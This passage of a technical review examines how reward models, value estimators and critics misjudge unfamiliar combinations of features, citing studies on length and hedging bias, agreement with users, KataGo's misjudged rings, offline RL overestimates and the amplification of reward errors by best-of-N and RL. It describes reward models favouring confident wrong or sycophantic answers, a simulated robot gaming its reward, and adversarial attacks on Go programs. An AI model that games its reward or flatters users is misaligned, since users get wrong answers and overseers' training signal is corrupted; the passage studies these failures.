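Accuracy on hard comparisons also depends on the underlying language model. The two 8B models in the Skywork V2 series share a training pipeline, but the one built on Llama scores 16 points higher on these comparisons than the one built on Qwen. Among the Qwen3 versions, accuracy on hard comparisons rises with size, from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion, with the two intermediate sizes at 59.7% and 67.9%. Accuracy on normal comparisons rises only half as much.

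RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B scores less than 8 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so style affects it relatively little. Most of its remaining errors are failures to recognise the right answer at all, which correcting for style would not fix.

RM-Bench has been public since 2024, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar comparisons. The combination of polished writing and a wrong answer may no longer be unusual for these models.

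### When length counts against a right answer

Developers have known for years that reward models tend to favour long answers, and several have curated their data to stop this. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues show in *One Bias After Another* (2026) that some newer models have the opposite fault. They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

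For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, a language model wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then rewrote the correct answers to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. The table gives the share of questions on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
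|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not tell right answers from wrong ones of the same length, and scored 83.7% only because the right answers had been made longer. The four newer models could tell them apart, but their scores fell by between 7.5 and 25 points when the right answer was padded. Fein and colleagues count it as an error when length alone makes a model prefer the wrong answer. Preferring a concise correct solution to a verbose one would be reasonable, but here the models were comparing the verbose solution with a wrong answer. Part of the drop would be justified if the rewriting sometimes introduced mistakes into the working.

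Skywork-Llama-8B leads RM-Bench, which classes a long correct answer against a shorter wrong one as an easy comparison. The model gets 97.0% of the easy comparisons right. On Fein and colleagues' version, which has simpler problems and much heavier padding, it gets 67.7%. A high benchmark score on one combination of length and correctness is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on a similar one.

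### Right answers that express doubt

Fein and colleagues also tested answers that express doubt. They argue that a reward model should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hesitant right answer, a hesitant wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Doubt should therefore lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, which is the same kind of interaction as in the previous section's confident-and-wrong example.

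One study put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers to questions from four datasets. When the right answer carried this phrase and the wrong one did not, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

When both answers were wrong, the models should have preferred the hesitant one, but they preferred the direct one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hesitant wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. On questions from the same set that it could rank correctly, it always preferred the direct right answer to the hesitant right one. One would expect this pattern from a model that added a fixed value for directness, whether the answer was right or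 wrong.

Of the measured failures, this one most closely matches the theory of additive scoring, but a combination missing from the training data may not be the cause. Annotators who cannot spot an error may themselves prefer the confident wrong answer. The training data would then have included the combination with misleading labels, and the reward model would have learned those labels accurately.

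A further test suggests that the models are not purely additive. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. They then correlated that result with whether the reward model could answer the question correctly. The correlation was about zero for DeBERTa and 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so at least one model's preference for stated confidence depended partly on whether it could answer the question.

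### Agreement with users, and the order of options

The value of agreeing with a user also depends on whether the user is right. To test how reward models handle this, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model already gave the correct option the highest score. They then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt and scored the options again.

| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's right answer |
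|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. A simple bonus for agreeing with the user would explain why AllenAI-Llama-8B often switched to a wrong answer that the user had suggested. It cannot explain everything in the table, because such a bonus would never make a model switch away from the right answer when the user had suggested it. Skywork-Llama-8B did so in 10.7% of those cases, so some of the changes must come from other effects of the added text.

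Fein and colleagues also moved the correct option among positions A to D. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy varied little across positions on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions (standard deviation 0.8 points), but varied much more on grade-school mathematics (7.6 points). When they listed the options in a sentence instead, accuracy differed by 24.3 points in mathematics depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but did not differ on another set of tasks. Testing this model only on those other tasks would have missed the effect of order.

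The paper does not establish which of these combinations appeared in the five models' training data. The failures may have occurred on combinations that were absent from that data, rare in it or badly labelled.

### The writing style of particular language models

Language models have recognisable habits of phrasing, and their outputs fill many preference datasets. Fein and colleagues measured whether rewards vary with these habits. For each of ten language models, they calculated how predictable a response was to that model compared with the median of the others, then correlated this with the reward. Across 4,800 responses, each reward model's average correlation was weak, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value. Correlations with particular language models reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the rewards ranked the responses.

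Unlike the tests of length and doubt, this one did not hold quality fixed. If one language model writes better answers, a good reward model should score answers in that model's style more highly on average. The correlations between style and reward therefore do not show how often a familiar style raises the score of a bad answer.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a related effect in reward models they trained themselves. One of their datasets, PRISM, contains answers from 21 language models. The language model that wrote each answer was the strongest predictor of what the reward models memorised. The reward models did worse when a usually popular language model had written the losing answer, moderately so on training pairs and substantially so on unseen pairs.

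### What reward models memorise and what they fall back on

Verhoeven and colleagues could see this difference because they controlled which pairs went into training. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, arranged so that each preference pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. For each pair they then calculated:

counterfactual memorisation = average P(recorded choice), pair in training − average P(recorded choice), pair held out

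Suppose models trained on the pair give the recorded choice a probability of 0.90. If models trained without the pair give it 0.85, memorisation is 0.05, and the models mostly learned the answer from other pairs. If models trained without the pair give it 0.30, memorisation is 0.60, and those models predict the opposite choice.

The researchers did this for about 58,000 pairs of responses from PRISM and about 137,000 from COMMUNITY, where the candidate answers to each prompt came from the same language model. They described each response with 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness and compliance with the request. A small neural network then predicted memorisation from the differences between the two responses and from details such as who wrote and rated them. They found three patterns.

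The reward models memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one response, though memorising pairs with only a slight preference would have been more useful. A model can easily reduce its training loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is clear. In PRISM, the training objective also used the strength of each preference, which may have directly encouraged this, but the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where the objective did not use preference strength.

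**Reward models can memorise how a dataset was made.** In PRISM, the models memorised which language model had written each response. In COMMUNITY, they memorised pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between these users' and other users' English or choice of topics, but almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

On response pairs not seen in training, the reward models relied on features that usually accompany preferred responses, especially greater length and compliance with the request. They had to memorise exceptions, such as a refusal that people preferred. The most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM included preferred responses that were very short, sometimes a single word.

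Applying simple rules to unseen pairs resembles the additive scoring that Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory predicts. But Verhoeven and colleagues held out individual pairs, not combinations of features. Other pairs in which the preferred response was brief stayed in the training data, so that combination was rare but not absent.

High memorisation also does not prove that the held-out prediction was bad. If one user chose a one-word answer on a whim, most people might still prefer the longer one, and the model would be correct to predict that. The memorisation estimates are also probably noisy, because each pair was held out only five times. The main runs used a reward model with one billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

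### GENIES: combinations known to be absent

In the 2023 paper *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues built a test that deliberately left out some combinations. It has 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for fine-tuning and a different one for testing. Most experiments used Meta's LLaMA-30B language model.

The models often remained accurate when only the subject changed. After learning to judge Python programs, LLaMA-30B judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Results were much worse on tests designed to separate instruction-following from features that usually accompany it, so accuracy on a new subject may not mean that a model has learned what following an instruction means. In one test, the prompt told the responder not to do something and then mentioned a $100 reward for doing it anyway, and fine-tuned reward models often preferred the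 disobedient response. They also favoured accurate answers when the user had explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

Clymer and colleagues concluded that the reward models favoured personas that resemble internet text, including its human biases and motives. They compared each model with a baseline that always picked the response that was more predictable to the language model before fine-tuning. LLaMA-30B agreed with this baseline more often (70% of test examples) than with the correct labels (66%).

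One explanation is that predictable text was also better text in the fine-tuning data, and the model learned this as a shortcut. The evidence for this was weak, with a correlation of only 0.2 between how well predictability identified the better text in the fine-tuning data and how often the model later shared the baseline's mistakes. Clymer and colleagues hypothesize instead that fine-tuning picks up features that were already common in pretraining text.

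The clearest example of a combination missing from training involved length. In one fine-tuning set, the better response was always the shorter one, and in the matching test set it was always the longer one. A model could therefore fit the training data equally well by choosing the shorter response or the better one. Clymer and colleagues included this shift among the 15 in their final benchmark, which they chose partly because ordinary fine-tuning generalised poorly on them. Many of the other difficult tests probably involved something new, such as a bribe, and so didn't test recombination alone.

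Lack of ability does not explain most of the failures. When Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned models on at most 650 examples from the test distribution, or from a version of it without misleading cues, the models reached close to 100% accuracy on most tasks. Larger models generalised better when the subject or difficulty changed, but were no better on average on the tests designed to expose misleading features.

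Neither Fein and colleagues nor Verhoeven and colleagues reran the 69 shifts, so the percentages describe 2023 models. But the 2026 results on length and agreement show that newer reward models still rely on features that usually go with good answers.

### Preferences that survive paraphrase

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of responses to personal questions. Both responses in a pair are accurate and helpful by general standards, but one addresses the particular user's needs and the other deliberately avoids them. The researchers asked whether reward models chose between the responses based on meaning or wording.

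A language model rewrote every response with different vocabulary and sentence structure but the same content. Six reward models then judged the pairs again.

| Reward model | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-1B | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| InternLM2-20B | 59.7% | 60.0% |

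No model's accuracy changed by more than 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error. If the models had been relying on particular phrases, rewriting should have lowered their accuracy more, so this is good evidence that their judgements do not depend on exact wording.

The paraphrasing test is weaker evidence about new combinations of substance and style. The same language model rewrote both responses, which probably reduced any difference in style between them, and the test never deliberately put the preferred response at a disadvantage. Accuracy could also have stayed stable because changes in individual judgements cancelled out. Skywork-V2-8B's starting accuracy in this test is 62.0%, but its average in the paper's main results is 68.5%, a gap three times as large as the biggest effect of paraphrasing.

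Ma and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to pick the preferred response from style alone, using features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common function words. These never exceeded 65% accuracy, so the researchers conclude that style predicts the preferred response too weakly to serve as a shortcut. But several of the reward models also scored about 65%, so style could still account for part of their success. As in most of the other studies, the researchers did not check the reward models' training data. A closer equivalent of RM-Bench's hard comparisons would rewrite the preferred response in a plainer style and leave the other polished.

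## Do value estimators make the same mistakes?

Value estimators also misjudge situations made from familiar parts, and one bad estimate can distort many others. The best-documented case is in the board game Go, where a program much stronger than any human can rate a win as almost certain when it is about to lose. This error may have a different cause from the reward-model errors. The evidence from robots and language models is more mixed, and in one case a learned model scored a new combination correctly.

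### The rings that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point that touches it. A cyclic group forms a closed ring, usually around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent can capture the ring by filling every empty point next to it, inside and outside.

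KataGo is an open-source, AlphaZero-style Go program whose value head learned to predict the winner by training on games KataGo played against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program purely to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

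The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring and then captured the ring. The attacker was not a strong player in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly before settling. The attacker's estimates of the same games changed much more slowly and were less confident.

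Other Go programs have the same weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional almost unbeatable.

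KataGo's developer, David Wu, already knew about the problem. He said it was discovered around 2020 or 2021 and recalled finding it in several other programs, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. But nobody seems to have used it to win games systematically until Wang and colleagues trained their attacker.

### Why more search did not fix the estimate

KataGo averages its value head's estimates over a tree search like AlphaZero's. Each trip through the tree counts as one visit. Wang and colleagues tested the attacker against the same KataGo network with different amounts of search.

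| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker's win rate at ten million visits is imprecise because it comes from only 50 games, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%, but the attacker clearly still won more often than it lost.

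Averaging cancels errors when the value head overrates some positions and underrates others, but it helps much less when the value head makes the same error throughout the tree. Suppose KataGo's ring is doomed, but the value head gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every position before the capture. If 950 of 1,000 visits stop before the capture and 50 reach it, the average estimate is still 94%.

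This example slightly understates how much search helps. Once the search finds a strong reply for the opponent, it explores that reply more often, which lowers the average. But it has to find the reply first, and KataGo's policy head, which proposes the moves to explore, may give the capturing moves a low probability. This would explain why search reduced the attacker's win rate without eliminating it. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo evaluated decisive positions more accurately with more search.

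### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's official training run began to include positions with a cyclic attack already under way. At first, only 0.08% of its self-play games started from them. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but the protection did not extend to new attackers. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, fine-tuned the attacker against the defended program. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and the fine-tuning took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.

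The fine-tuned attacker used only a slight variant of the old strategy, with a larger, more oblong ring. It still won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024 that used 65,536 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against a December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

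The researchers then tried to exhaust the possible attacks over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, which was its opponent in 18% of its training games, and then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on, and it could still beat the earlier ones.

After nine rounds, the final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training it took about a quarter of the computing power that went into the defended program, including KataGo's original training. Another new attacker won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence offered some protection when KataGo searched deeply. Finding attacks was the main bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

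KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes a board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program won two of three games against professionals.

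An attacker fine-tuned against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the mistake. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is another likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

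In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of this research, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attack on the transformer still relies on a cyclic group. The attack that won 81% of games after the nine rounds of training also relies on one.

KataGo is still in active development. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, added experimental support for training transformers, although the game-playing engine could not yet run them (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026). No one appears to have published a test of a cyclic attack on any network newer than May 2024, so it is unclear whether the current networks are still vulnerable.

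### A new combination or a missing feature?

KataGo has seen countless connected stones and surrounded groups, so a cyclic group could be described as a new combination of familiar features. That description also fits almost every Go position, and KataGo judges most of them very well. For the ring itself to be one of the features in a new combination, the network would need to represent internally whether a group forms a closed ring.

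Tseng and colleagues think this representation is missing. They write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". If they are right, KataGo's problem differs from that of a reward model that recognises both confidence and error but has never had to score them together.

The failed defences support their view. If KataGo already represented rings and only misjudged their safety, training on some rings should have taught it about others. But small changes to the stones inside the ring fooled it again, even though these changes make little difference to the correct play and humans handle them easily.

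Wang and colleagues found some contrary evidence when they compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activity was similar at layer 25 but differed sharply in a few channels at layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. Some part of the network therefore responds to whether the ring is closed, but that part may be miscalculating the group's safety without representing rings as a general category.

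The cause could also change as training continues. Once KataGo has learned about some rings, a familiar kind of ring around an unfamiliar arrangement of stones becomes a new combination. A network that had memorised particular rings together with their contents would fail on such combinations, which would resemble the look-up behaviour Lippl and Stachenfeld describe. This explanation is untested because neither Go study varied the ring and its contents independently while withholding chosen combinations.

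A failure to combine the repetition rule with the position can't fully explain KataGo's mistake in the gift attack, because giving away the two stones would not help KataGo even if the rule did not apply. The attack is therefore not clearly a better example of recombination, even though KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves that rule forbids.

### How one wrong value spreads

KataGo's value head learns from the results of finished games, so its mistakes mainly affect the search and the choice of moves. Many other value estimators learn partly from their own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Their training target for a state is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state, usually reduced slightly because it lies in the future. Bootstrapping lets a system learn before an episode ends, but it also passes errors back to earlier states.

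Suppose a robot learns to pick up tins and eggs from a fixed set of recordings. It can use a soft or a hard grip, but no recording shows it gripping an egg hard. The values in this example are invented.

| | Soft grip | Hard grip |
|---|---|---|
| **Tin** | 4 | 6 |
| **Egg** | 5 | 0 (absent from training) |

A hard grip adds 2 to the value of picking up a tin. A value estimator that adds up the parts therefore gives gripping an egg hard a value of 7, with 5 for the egg and 2 for the hard grip. The true value is 0 because the egg breaks.

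A common training rule sets the value of a state to the highest estimated value of any available action. When the egg is in front of the robot, the best action is the soft grip, worth 5, but the rule uses the false estimate of 7 for the hard grip. If values shrink by 10% with each step back in time, the state one step earlier gets 6.3 instead of 4.5, and the state before that gets 5.67 instead of 4.05. The estimator overrates both earlier states by 40%, even if they are completely familiar.

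**Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours overestimates.** Rating the hard grip 7 points too high changes both the robot's choice and the training target. If the estimator had instead rated it 7 points too low, at −7, the robot would have chosen the soft grip and the target would have been correct.

Random errors cause the same problem even when they average out to zero. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate will be 6 unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The highest estimate therefore averages almost 6, although no single action tends to be overrated.

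A robot that is still practising would try the action, break an egg and correct its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the robot learns only from a fixed dataset, so it can't try the action. Further training on the same recordings may only spread the error.

### Pessimism and its costs

The standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism: giving lower values to actions with little data. One method is to train two value estimators and use the lower estimate. If one estimator gives the hard grip on the egg a value of 7 and the other gives it 3, the robot uses 3. If both give the soft grip 5, the robot correctly chooses the soft grip.

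Another method is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. The average of 7 and 3 is 5, and their standard deviation is 2, so subtracting one standard deviation also gives 3.

Both methods depend on the estimators disagreeing about the unfamiliar case. If the estimators add up the parts in the same way, each will give the egg 7 and pessimism will change nothing. Pessimism can also reject good combinations just because they are new.

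*MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of pessimism for simulated robots that learn from camera images. The system learns a model that predicts future images and rewards, trains a policy partly inside that model, and then lets the policy practise in the simulator. It uses the lower of two value estimates and penalises predictions on which several versions of the learned model disagree. It also encourages the policy to imitate successful recordings.

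When the researchers removed both the disagreement penalty and the imitation, the robot learned to knock a kettle into place and smash a light switch with its head. But Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that too much pessimism can stop a system from exploring or generalising beyond its data.

### A new combination that a robot model scored correctly

Rafailov and colleagues also report a clear success. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had four tasks, involving a microwave, a kettle, a burner and a light switch, and earned one point for each. No recording in the fixed dataset showed all four completed, so the highest reward in the data was 3. The dataset also lacked pieces that could be joined into a complete solution.

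The researchers tested the learned model before the robot had practised in the simulator, using successful episodes from the fully trained agent. They showed the model the images up to the completion of the third object, then had it predict the results of the agent's remaining actions. Its predicted images correctly showed all four objects in their final positions, and it predicted rewards of up to 4, with an average of 3.63.

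This success fits the theory of additive scoring. Each object is worth one point whatever happens to the others, so adding up the parts gives the right answer. The average is slightly below 4, as we would expect from a memorisation leak, but small errors in the predicted images could have the same effect. The model was also predicting reward, which is easier than predicting how well a policy will do over the rest of an episode.

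A policy acting inside the learned model also handled all four objects, with an average final reward of 3.52. Rafailov and colleagues still concluded that the fixed dataset was not enough to learn the kitchen's physics adequately. After practicing in the simulator, the robot completed the full task 90.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for DreamerV2, an earlier method that also learns a model of its environment.

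### Process reward models on harder questions

Process reward models are often used on questions or styles of reasoning that differ from those in their training data. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish between a shift in the questions and a shift in the steps. The questions shift, for example, when a model trained on school mathematics has to judge solutions to olympiad problems, and the steps shift when a model trained on GPT's solutions has to judge Qwen's.

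They tested a range of models on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that every step is correct. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero. The four sets of questions get broadly harder from left to right.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
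|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| RetrievalPRM-7B | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (a general reasoning model) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |

Difficulty alone could explain much of the decline. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the Qwen process reward model drops 24 points, and QwQ, which is not a specialised process reward model, drops a similar 27. Skywork drops 50, so it probably also has trouble with unfamiliar questions.

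The models also make different mistakes. Skywork accepts 82.9% of the sound solutions in GSM8K but only 31.9% of those in OlympiadBench, so it often flags errors that are not there. The Qwen model still accepts 87.3% of sound OlympiadBench solutions, but it locates the first error in only 35.7% of the flawed ones. A policy trained on the Skywork scores could learn to avoid sound but unfamiliar reasoning, while one trained on the Qwen scores could be rewarded for mistakes.

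Math-Shepherd is a value estimator because it was trained on whether sampled continuations reached the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K was trained on human labels for each step. Both do worse on harder questions, but ProcessBench scores models on judging whether a step is correct, so a value estimator may lose points even when it accurately predicts the chance of success.

Zhu and colleagues' own model, RetrievalPRM, retrieves similar questions and steps with known labels and uses them as context when judging a new step. Its average score was 59.9 without retrieval, 63.0 with retrieved steps, 65.0 with retrieved questions and 65.8 with both. Retrieved steps helped most on the harder sets. This suggests that the model could often use a relevant example. However, the retrieval data included GSM8K and MATH problems, which may have made those two sets easier.

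There is weaker evidence about how value estimators judge another model's steps. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single question, for which GPT-4o analysed the numbers, a large Qwen model solved equations and a small Qwen model tried possibilities one by one. Retrieving steps helped, which is consistent with such a problem, but they did not measure how accuracy changed when different models answered the same questions. That experiment would come closer to testing new combinations, since the question and the style of reasoning could each be familiar.

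Removing human labels from training does not prevent the decline. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model on the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step. The reward model scored 58.3 on GSM8K and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. A general language model that judged each solution separately scored 49.8 and 26.6 on the same benchmarks.

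Gadetsky and colleagues also had process reward models choose the best of eight answers from the same policy. Skywork had the highest average accuracy, at 60.8%, despite its poor ProcessBench scores on hard questions. Math-Shepherd and the Qwen model both reached 60.4%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. The differences between the models are within the margin of error, so models that scored much better at locating errors did not choose noticeably better answers.

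### Critics that reason before they predict

A critic in language-model training usually reads a partial answer and outputs a number in a single pass. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls this a discriminative critic and compares it with a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Generative reward models judge whole responses in a similar way.

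The researchers argue that a discriminative critic may not have enough computing steps, however much data it has. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, while some value functions need more sequential steps as the problem grows. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a single pass can't calculate all of these functions, but a model that writes intermediate reasoning can. The theory proves only that such hard cases exist, not whether ordinary mathematics problems are among them.

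Shan and colleagues froze a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics to predict its success from partial solutions. They estimated the true chance of success by having the policy finish each partial solution several times. Discriminative critics made similar errors at every size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and their results varied sharply between training runs. Generative critics made smaller errors at every size, and larger ones were more accurate.

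The researchers then tested both kinds of critic on datasets they judged increasingly unlike the training data. The table gives mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Shift | Discriminative | Generative | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
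| GPQA (science) | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

An error of 0.0666 means that the predicted chance of success was typically off by about 26 percentage points. The generative critic's advantage was more than twice as large on the two datasets with the greatest shift as on familiar problems. Shan and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic relies on patterns of reasoning that carry over to new problems.

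The errors do not rise steadily as the shift grows, and the discriminative critic did better on AIME and GPQA than on the kind of data it was trained on. This may be because the policy fails most of the hardest problems, so a critic can achieve a low error by almost always predicting failure. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty and do not withhold a known combination of features, so the comparison is better evidence about unfamiliar problems in general than about recombination.

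A critic also has to rank possible next steps, and it can't do that if it always predicts failure. When Shan and colleagues offered eight candidate continuations, the discriminative critic picked the best one 20.4% of the time and the generative critic 33.2%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Information about the policy also makes value estimates more accurate. GPT-5, without any training as a critic, had an error of 0.164 when given only the problem and the partial solution, and 0.129 when the prompt also described the policy's size and average success rate. With the same description, the trained generative critic had an error of 0.051.

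The generative critic's better estimates led to a modest improvement in the policy. After reinforcement learning, policies trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for those trained with a discriminative critic. Each training iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation.

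## What happens when a deployed system is optimised against a model with such errors?

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, so an error that affects 1% of them lowers its accuracy by only a point or two. Optimisation changes the set, because the policy produces more of whatever scores well. If the overrated 1% also has the highest scores, those responses will become more common.

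### Picking the best of many samples

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses fall in a cell that the reward model scores above all others. The probability that N independent samples all miss that cell is 0.99^N, so the winner comes from it with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

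| Samples (N) | Chance that the winner comes from the 1% cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

The size of the error makes no difference here, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The outcome depends on whether the policy also writes an answer that scores higher. In the earlier confident-and-wrong example, an additive reward model gave a confident wrong answer a score of 1, level with a hedged right answer and below a confident right one, although its true value was −3. On a question that the policy usually gets right, best-of-N will normally pick a confident right answer, which helps. If the policy always gets a question wrong and 10% of its answers are confident, the best of 16 is a confident wrong answer 81% of the time, and the average true value falls from −0.3 to −2.4. The average over a set of questions could still rise if the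 policy knows most of the answers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for how much best-of-N selection changes the frequency of any behaviour. The change equals N times the covariance between the behaviour and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the policy's own responses that score no higher than a given response. At N = 64, U^(N−1) is about 0.53 for a response at the 99th percentile of scores and 0.001 for one at the 90th. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on which responses the reward model scores highest, while an ordinary accuracy test counts mistakes at every score level.

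### Training the policy against the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. KL divergence measures the distance between the two, and training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means more optimisation pressure. The ideal solution gives each response y a probability proportional to

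(probability under the reference policy) × exp(r(y)/β)

with r(y) the learned reward. Algorithms such as PPO only approximate this solution, but it shows how errors grow.

Suppose the reward model scores the earlier cell, which holds 1% of responses, 2 points above everything else. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the cell's odds by e^(2/0.5), or about 54.6. This raises them from 1 to 99 to 54.6 to 99, so the cell now holds about 36% of responses. At β = 1 it would hold 7%, and at β = 0.25 it would hold 97%. Unlike in best-of-N, the size of the overestimate matters a great deal.

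The KL penalty is a weak defence against this kind of error. Raising a single cell's probability from 1% to 36% adds only about 1 nat of divergence (the unit for natural logarithms). The conventional figure for best-of-64 sampling is log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats, so a developer who monitored only the total divergence would think the policy had barely changed.

Even a tie between two scores can do harm. The confident wrong answer and the hedged right one scored the same, so training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If they had received their true values of −3 and 1, training at β = 0.5 would have made the wrong answer about 3,000 times rarer relative to the right one.

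### Overoptimisation in experiments

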